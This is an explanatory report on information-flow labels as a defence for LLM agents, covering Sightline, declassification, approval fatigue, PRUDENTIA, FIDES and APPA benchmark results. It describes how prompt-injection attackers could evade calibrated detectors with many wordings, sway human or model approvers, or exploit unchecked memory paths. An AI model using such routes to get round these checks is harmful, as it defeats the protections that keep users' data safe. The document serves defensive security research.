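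The effect on blocked actions may be smaller still, because a restriction disappears only if every input that carries it is unused. With one secret input and an unused share of 13%, the secret label is spurious 13% of the time. With two independent secret inputs, the figure is 0.13² ≈ 1.7%, and with three it is about 0.2%. But inputs are sometimes unused together, for example when the model refuses a request, so the true figures are probably higher.

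Programmers usually put data into a prompt because the model needs it, and the call sites in this study had fewer than two inputs on average. An agent accumulates results from many steps, so more of its labels are probably spurious. The study used a language model to generate plausible inputs from the surrounding code, and other language models to judge which inputs reached the output. Even so, most labels at these call sites were warranted, so better tracking alone would leave most of the creep in place.

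Xu and colleagues also applied Sightline to 120 recorded steps of an agent under attack in AgentDojo. With up to 5% misses allowed, Sightline removed 50.0% of the labels from unused inputs, while AttnTrace removed 38.3%. A policy that blocks untrusted actions would still have stopped all 34 attack calls. But with only 34 calls, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%. The test replayed finished runs, so it does not show how many more tasks the agent would have completed.

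### Calibration against an attacker

Sightline offers a statistical guarantee, but if it wrongly removes a secret label, text containing the secret can leave the system. The search and RTBAS use a rerun, so the same mistake means the model has to work without the secret.

Misses also accumulate over several steps. Suppose an agent summarises a document, then summarises the summary, and so on for ten model calls. If each call independently loses the document's label 1% of the time, the label survives all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. At 5%, this falls to 0.60. Conservative propagation would preserve the label every time.

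The larger problem is that calibration assumes new examples resemble the old ones. Sightline passed a reasonable test of this assumption on ordinary data, since its miss rate stayed near 1% when the calibration examples came from a different collection of programs. But an attacker does not write typical text. If 1% of inputs escape detection and an attacker tries 100 independent wordings, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The attacker could test the wordings privately, because the models are open and Xu and colleagues plan to release the trained classifiers, although not knowing the rest of the agent's context would make this harder.

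*AttnTrace* reports a direct test of this kind, which used optimisation to write text that would produce a malicious output while receiving little attention. Lowering the attention enough to escape detection was difficult, even though the test made this easier by using attention from only one layer of the model. The result is encouraging, but it covers a different method and one kind of attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that persistent attackers have repeatedly evaded defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Until someone tests Sightline against attacks designed for it, its miss rate is better evidence about accidental leaks than about prompt injection.

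A system could combine the approaches by using Sightline's fast estimate to choose which inputs to remove and then running the model again without them. If the estimate missed an influential input, the new output would be less accurate instead of less secure. The system would need a second run each time it dropped a label, and the choice of inputs could still leak information.

### Graded labels

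Some researchers propose recording how strongly an input influenced an output, instead of simply keeping or dropping the input's label. Cai and colleagues attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. Such a label could distinguish a count over 1,000 records from a copy of those records.

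An estimate of influence can inform the decision to release data, but a sink still has to allow or block each action, so someone must choose how much disclosure the owner should accept. The system must also add up what it has already released, since many small disclosures can together reveal a secret.

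## Declassification, endorsement and human approval

A graded label can show how much a summary reveals about a confidential contract, but someone with authority over the contract has to decide whether to release the summary. Someone also has to decide whether an agent may pay a stranger's genuine invoice, because the payment depends on untrusted text. The labels in both cases are warranted, so only an authorised exception can relax them. This exception is called declassification for secrets and endorsement for untrusted data. Labels stop protecting the data wherever an exception applies, so a system that constantly needs exceptions protects little.

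### Owners relax their own restrictions

According to Myers and Liskov, every practical information-flow system lets someone weaken the restrictions, because real applications cannot work under strict control. Earlier systems gave this power to a program that everyone had to trust. This does not work in the WebTax example, where the customer, Bob, and the software firm, Preparer, have no program that they both trust. Myers and Liskov therefore define a label as a list of policies. Each policy names an owner and the readers that the owner allows, and owners can relax only their own policies.

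The finished tax form has the label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}, which nobody satisfies. Let A be a label that contains one policy for each party whose authority the program holds, with no permitted readers. The program may then change the label L₁ to L₂ if

L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ A

WebTax runs with Preparer's authority, so A is {Preparer: no one}. It may relabel the form as {Bob: Bob}, because joining that label with A gives {Bob: Bob; Preparer: no one}, which is at least as restrictive as the original label. It may not drop Bob's policy, because A contains no policy owned by Bob. Bob can now read his tax return, but WebTax still cannot publish his income. Only the small part of WebTax that hands over the finished form needs Preparer's authority, which limits the damage that a bug elsewhere in the program can do to the database.

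The form still reveals something about the database, and Bob could learn more by submitting many sets of figures and comparing the results. Myers and Liskov suggest that Preparer can accept this leak if it charges more for each form than the information in it is worth. An assistant that answers unlimited free questions about a confidential file lacks this protection.

### Counting exceptions in real programs

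Myers and Liskov expected programs to need declassification infrequently. Two later web applications in Jif, the version of Java that checks labels, needed it often. One delivers messages after reviewers have approved them, and the other is a shared calendar. Together with their shared user-management library, they have 4,029 lines of code and 180 annotations that declassify or endorse data, about one for every 22 lines. A single release often takes several annotations, such as one for each field of a record, so the 180 annotations make up 39 separate exceptions.

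| Part | Lines of code | Exceptions for access to shared data | Exceptions the application requires | Exceptions due to imprecise tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| message system | 1,325 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| calendar | 1,779 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| user library | 925 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Better tracking would have removed only one of the 39 exceptions. Twelve are part of the application's purpose. For instance, when a user adds someone to a calendar event, that person gains the right to see its details. The other 26 exist because the programmers chose to give shared data a label that only the application could relax, so that all access had to go through code with the application's authority. Other labels would have needed fewer exceptions but given less control. The count leaves out spurious flows that programmers removed by rewriting code, so it probably understates the trouble that imprecision caused.

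Trusted code can also lie outside the labelled program. Civitas, the voting system with over 13,000 lines of Jif, relies on about 8,000 lines of ordinary Java for input, output and cryptography. Jif's checker does not analyse the Java code, so a mistake there could expose a vote without any declassification in the Jif code.

To learn what a program can release, an auditor has to find and read every exception. *Trusted declassification* proposes moving these exceptions into the policy, where each party names the functions it trusts to release its data. A reader of the policy can then work out the permitted flows without reading any particular program. The paper proves a modified noninterference property that allows for the trusted functions, and reports experience with a secure email client. The proof cannot show that a trusted function releases only what it should. If each of 39 exceptions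 had an independent 1% chance of releasing too much, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99³⁹ ≈ 32%.

### What makes an exception safe

An exception is safe only if the right person approves it, the release is narrow, and an attacker can't trigger it. In the message system, each reviewer's approval removes only that reviewer's restriction, so the recipient can't read the message until every reviewer has approved it. The system should release the fact someone needs rather than the file containing it, and it should count repeated releases. Nobody should be able to influence whether they receive data or which data they receive. Researchers call this condition *robust declassification*. The rules of Kolluri and colleagues apply a version of it to agents. An agent may send confidential data to someone outside the reader list if it chose the call in a trusted context, because then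 no stranger can have prompted the release. This rule treats the user's request as consent, which is reasonable for the user's own files but less so for a file that a colleague shared in confidence.

Knowing where data came from helps with endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, could justify a less restrictive label. But a signature proves only who produced the text. The maintainer may have made a mistake or copied a stranger's instruction, so the policy still has to specify what the agent may do with signed text.

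### Approvals given by habit

Many agents ask the user to approve exceptions to the information-flow policy. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The user would see a harmful request about once every 20 days, and approving every request unread would be the right decision 99.9% of the time. Users therefore learn from experience to approve requests without reading them.

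Kolluri and colleagues call this *confirmation fatigue* and cite research from 2011 and 2016. *APPA* cites Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings. These studies predate today's agents, so they support the general worry but do not show how often people approve a harmful tool call. People can also approve a request because they misunderstand it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this among the ways people undermine a secure design, and two of the eleven real attacks it analyses involved human weaknesses of some kind.

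Labels can reduce the number of approval requests, but they can't replace a person who checks for ordinary mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues point out that a tool call can satisfy every label rule even if the model misread the user's request or made up a figure.

### Endorsing data or approving calls

PRUDENTIA, a policy-aware version of FIDES, lets the user either approve a single blocked call or endorse a hidden piece of data when the planner opens it. If the user endorses an email that lists ten tasks, the software relabels it as trusted and all ten calls pass, so the user answers one question instead of ten. The planner can skip the endorsement if it will only report to the user afterwards, as in the password-reset task.

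Endorsing an email reduces the number of approval requests because an endorsement permits more than approval of a single action. Someone who approves a payment sees the recipient and the amount, whereas someone who endorses an email vouches for all of it, including any line they overlooked. If an attacker added an eleventh task to an email that listed ten, a user approving each task separately would see a request for it. If the user had endorsed the email instead, the agent could carry out the added task without asking.

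For confidential data, PRUDENTIA offers only the approval of individual calls. Kolluri and colleagues left out a general declassification option because whether data should be disclosed depends heavily on the situation. For example, the same message about an illness may be appropriate to send to a doctor but not to an employer.

The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent completed when people could approve blocked calls, followed by the number of interventions over those completed tasks. An endorsement counts as one intervention.

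| Model | Agent that asks before every consequential action | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2%, 59.4 | 56.3%, 7.8 | 61.4%, 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 62.5%, 48.2 | 64.3%, 18.8 | 69.8%, 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 70.1%, 48.6 | 75.7%, 36.8 | 73.2%, 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3%, 52.0 | 78.9%, 41.3 | 80.0%, 7.3 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed about one intervention for every eleven completed tasks, while the agent that always asked needed about three for every four. Allowing at most one intervention per task was almost enough, since PRUDENTIA then completed 79.5% of tasks. The benefit depends on the model, however. With GPT-4o, the only one of the four models that does not reason at length before answering, PRUDENTIA needed three times as many interventions as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without intervention (42.5% against 50.3%).

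No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the interventions in recorded runs and assumed that a person would have agreed to each. They left out failed tasks, in which the agent often tried one blocked action after another, so a real user would face more requests than the table shows. The results measure how often the agent would interrupt someone, but not how well that person would judge the requests.

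An attacker can't stop the software from asking a person for approval, because the label check triggers the request and the model can't override it. But the attacker may influence the text that the person sees. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the request to future work, and suggest that it show the labels and the origin of the data, which the attacker can't change.

### APPA's checks before and after each call

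The system in *APPA* keeps approvals as narrow as possible and tries to reduce the need for them by offering other ways around a block.

Before a tool runs, APPA computes the label that the context would have afterwards. If the context has label L and the policy declares label d for the tool's result, APPA checks the recipients and the required trust against L ⊔ d. A check against L alone would miss leaks from a tool that reads and sends data in one step. In one test, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. Before the call, outsiders may see everything in the context, so a check against L would allow the call, and the tool would send the ledger before its label reached the context. L ⊔ d excludes outsiders, so APPA blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

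The declared label can be wrong because an outside service may return something unexpected, so APPA also checks the actual result before adding it to the context. This second check can't undo an email the tool has already sent, but it can keep unsuitable data away from the model.

Companies rarely have labels for all their tools. APPA marks the result of an unlabelled tool as unknown and lets the agent continue until a check needs the missing label. A registered procedure then assigns one, within a limit the policy sets in advance. If no such procedure exists, the check fails. Companies can therefore introduce labels gradually, but a procedure that assigns too permissive a label can still cause a leak within that limit.

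### Ways around a blocked call

Reading more data can't unblock a release, so APPA searches for registered steps that can. The search covers a finite set of states and finds a route whenever the policy contains one. It excludes changes outside the policy, such as an owner adding a reader to a document.

| Step | What it changes | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| carry out a required earlier action, such as logging a clearance | the record of completed actions | the tool's report that the action succeeded |
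| get an approval for this call | nothing that lasts beyond the call | the person, rule or model that approves |
| put the data through a trusted transformation | the label of the rewritten data | the code that rewrites it |
| read the data in a child branch | the label of the branch only | the check on what the branch returns |

Suppose an agent has to read a customer's support ticket that only staff may see, then file a public bug report, and then email someone outside the company. If it reads the ticket in its main context, it can no longer file the public report. APPA makes the agent either explicitly accept this restriction or avoid it. To avoid it, the agent can have a trusted program remove the private details first, or read the ticket in a branch. If it accepts the restriction, it can still ask for approval to send the email.

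An approval applies only to the exact call, including its recipient and text. The agent can't reuse it for a second email or change the wording afterwards, and the approval doesn't change the context's label. The approving authority can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, and the policy limits what each may allow. An attacker can't use text to forge an approval or extend those limits, but might still use it to persuade an authority to approve something harmful within them. This is a particular concern if the authority is a language model.

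A trusted transformation is a declassifier in the sense used in *Trusted declassification*. In one test, the agent must email the name of an employee's onboarding buddy without revealing anything else from her personnel file. A redaction program reads the file and produces a version with a less restrictive label. The agent doesn't need approval each time, but if the program misses a personal detail, the new label allows that detail to leave the company.

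### Child branches with fixed answers

APPA's child branches build on LIO's toLabeled blocks. A branch starts with a copy of the conversation so far and with the parent's label. If it started with an unrestricted label, an agent that had read a secret could open a branch and send the secret from there. What the branch reads raises only its own label, and approvals do not pass between parent and branch.

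The parent can discard the branch, which leaves the parent's label unchanged. It can accept an ordinary result and join the result's label to its own. Or it can use a typed answer, much as FIDES's design does, and fix the answer's form before the branch reads anything untrusted. The answer can contain yes-or-no values, numbers within limits, items from closed lists, and bounded combinations of these, but not free text. For a page from a public issue tracker, the answer might consist of a ticket number, a severity and a component name.

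The form limits how much information an answer can carry. With 10,000 possible ticket numbers, four severities and eight components, an answer carries at most log₂(10,000 × 4 × 8) ≈ 18 bits. That is too little for a hidden instruction, but enough to mark a trivial bug as critical. APPA checks the answer's form but cannot check whether the answer is true, so the answer stays untrusted unless the company's policy endorses it. The same applies to secrets. LIO returns a block's result sealed, whereas APPA lets the parent read the answer at once, and the company's policy has to justify the difference.

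Discarding a branch does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. APPA therefore keeps one record of completed actions for the parent and all its branches, so an agent can't evade a rule against sending something twice by opening a new branch. This shared record can also leak information from a branch. In one test, a branch reviews a confidential personnel file and logs that the review is complete, and the parent then announces this to the whole company. If the branch logged the review only for certain employees, the announcement would reveal something about them. *APPA* guarantees that someone authorised and recorded each exception to a release rule, which is weaker than noninterference.

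### Test results for APPA

The APPA team used two benchmarks. Bench-Corp, which they wrote, has 20 office tasks such as sending each employee only their own performance review. AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, has 24 tasks that involve poisoned memory, hijacked goals and data theft. Three 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, attempted every task five times with normal instructions and five times with instructions that encouraged them to obey planted text.

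For comparison, the team set up two versions of FIDES's mechanisms with Microsoft's Agent Framework. One only tracked labels and checked calls, and the other also hid data and used a quarantined model. The table pools results across the three models and both kinds of instructions.

| Agent | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks that succeeded | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks that succeeded |
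|---|---|---|---|---|
| no protection | 91.0% | 32.8% | 90.0% | 32.6% |
| APPA | 89.2% | 0% | 70.8% | 0% |
| FIDES, labels and checks | 40.5% | 31.7% | 66.4% | 14.4% |
| FIDES, with hidden data | 41.0% | 31.2% | 47.4% | 8.6% |

On Bench-Corp, APPA stopped all the attacks and reduced task completion by less than two percentage points. On AgentThreatBench, task completion fell by about 19 points, partly because the scoring rejected some correct answers to the memory tasks that lacked an exact phrase.

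The team then removed parts of APPA and ran Bench-Corp again with GPT-5.6 Luna. The full system had completed 88.0% of the tasks. It completed 56.5% without child branches and 35.0% without the plans for getting around a block. No attack succeeded in either case, so these parts helped APPA complete tasks but did not add protection. But the team had designed the tasks to exercise APPA's mechanisms, so an office with simpler work would probably lose less by removing these parts.

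The comparison with FIDES is weak evidence of how FIDES performs in general. On Bench-Corp, both FIDES versions let through nearly as many attacks as a system with no protection, because the policies the team gave them did not cover many of the rules the benchmark tests, such as exact recipients, required approvals and a limit of one release. A better policy could have stopped some of these attacks. On the memory tasks of AgentThreatBench, the simpler FIDES version did not check the path from memory to the user. With normal instructions it completed all 150 attempts, while APPA completed 71. When the instructions encouraged the models to obey planted text, 103 of 150 attacks succeeded through this unchecked path.

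Earlier tests of agents mostly used AgentDojo. The team left it out partly because its attacks no longer work on some current models. GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed none of the planted instructions in 160 unprotected runs. AgentDojo's tasks also tend to end with the first important action, so an agent gains nothing from keeping its context unrestricted for later steps. This suggests that AgentDojo understates the value of branches and other ways to preserve a label.

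No attack on APPA succeeded in 1,320 runs, but those runs repeated only 44 task designs. The true attack success rate would very likely be below 0.3% if the runs were independent, but it could be as high as about 7% if each design counts only once. The lead author, Arseny Kravchenko, is at Archestra, a company in this field, and the team wrote the policies, one of the two benchmarks and the versions of FIDES used for comparison. The team left approval fatigue to future work, so it is still unclear how often APPA's single-use approvals would interrupt people in a real office.
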